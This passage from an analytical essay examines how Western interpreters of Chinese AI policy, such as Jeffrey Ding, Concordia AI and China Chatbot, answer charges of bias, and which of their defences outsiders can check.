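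One commenter, who had learned a lot from Ding's book, objected that the post did not take seriously the possibility that AI will improve very rapidly, especially if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Ding had briefly considered this. He described an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product while three engineers spent their Fridays cleaning up its poor work, and argued that a whole economy would take far longer to adjust. The commenter still has a point, because past technologies did not help to invent their successors. Ding gives good evidence about how organizations adopt new tools, but much weaker evidence about how fast the tools will change.

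Ding ended by suggesting that few experts had criticized the paper because many of them, including several former Biden administration officials, now work for Anthropic, and others hope to. Readers can check from public announcements who works there, but not who hopes to. Like the sceptics' charge against Concordia AI, Ding's suggestion is that people keep quiet about those who can help or harm them, and it is just as hard to prove. Anthropic does not seem to have replied.

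About a week later the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily also attacked the company. Its *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) describes Anthropic as a technology company that had overstepped its role by advising Washington on how to contain China. A hostile reader could use the timing to suggest that Ding repeats Beijing's views, but Ding had been making his argument about slow adoption for years. His case also rests mainly on the history of technology, which readers can examine, while the newspaper was partly questioning Anthropic's right to speak on the subject.

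### Which defences outsiders can check

Interpreters rarely answer charges of bias directly. They defend themselves mostly through their working habits, and an outsider can check some of these much more easily than others:

| Defence | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the original text | Whether the translation and summary are accurate | Why the interpreter chose that text |
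| Separating fact from inference | Whether the conclusion follows from the stated facts | Relevant facts the interpreter left out |
| Reporting unwelcome findings | The findings, if others can repeat the work | Worse findings that never appeared |
| Disclosing interests | Whether the disclosed tie exists | Other ties, and the effect of any tie |
| Admitting errors | The correction, against the earlier claim | Errors that nobody noticed |

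Publishing the original text is the strongest defence against charges of bias, because it lets opponents prove the interpreter wrong. Colville could challenge Singer in detail because the companies' pledge and the standard for chatbots were both public. Interpreters can still show bias in which texts they choose. Ding partly addresses this in ChinAI by putting lists of articles to a vote, so readers can see what he did not translate.

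Separating fact from inference works best when the interpreter also admits what is unknown. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, published just before CnAISDA's first event, said it was unclear "who, if anyone, leads the group" and that its writers had found only a few references to the group on Chinese social media. Readers could then judge the rest of the piece knowing how little the search had found.

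A finding is persuasive if the interpreter had a reason to prefer a different one. AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, which was unwelcome news for anyone hoping it would become a strong partner for Western institutes. Concordia AI's low safety scores for Chinese models are easier to trust because they are consistent with FAR.AI's work on jailbreaks.

Disclosure is weaker because readers see only what the interpreter chooses to reveal, but it can still be useful. In May 2026 Colville spent nine days visiting DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba Cloud and other Chinese companies with a group of Western experts. In China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, he warned readers that his sources were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". He also passed on an unflattering report in *The Beijing News*, in which an anonymous source claimed to have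 more practical experience than the visitors and called the trip a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Colville is one of the more sceptical interpreters, so the problem of managed access isn't limited to enthusiasts. Given his warning, readers can discount what he heard, but they can't know by how much.

Labels such as "independent" and "reader-supported" are the hardest to check, since organizations choose their own and the terms have no fixed meaning. Corrections are stronger evidence because they require the interpreter to admit a mistake publicly. When Ding withdrew his claim that a Chinese safety benchmark was shrinking, anyone could compare the two issues of ChinAI. An interpreter who never publishes a correction may be very careful or may not look for mistakes.

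Analysts' old interviews can also be checked against later events. In a June 2023 interview, Ding said he expected China's regulator to soften its draft rules on generative AI, and it did so the next month. He also said that Chinese companies could not benefit from open-source techniques to spread AI faster, but by 2026 most of the derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese ones.

None of these habits fully answers the charge of selective coverage. An outside audit could, but nobody appears to have tried one. Someone who reads Chinese could choose a month in advance, list everything the main regulators and standards bodies published on AI, and record what each interpreter covered, summarized or ignored. If Concordia AI tended to skip the discouraging documents, or ChinaTalk the encouraging ones, the pattern would be visible whoever paid for the work.
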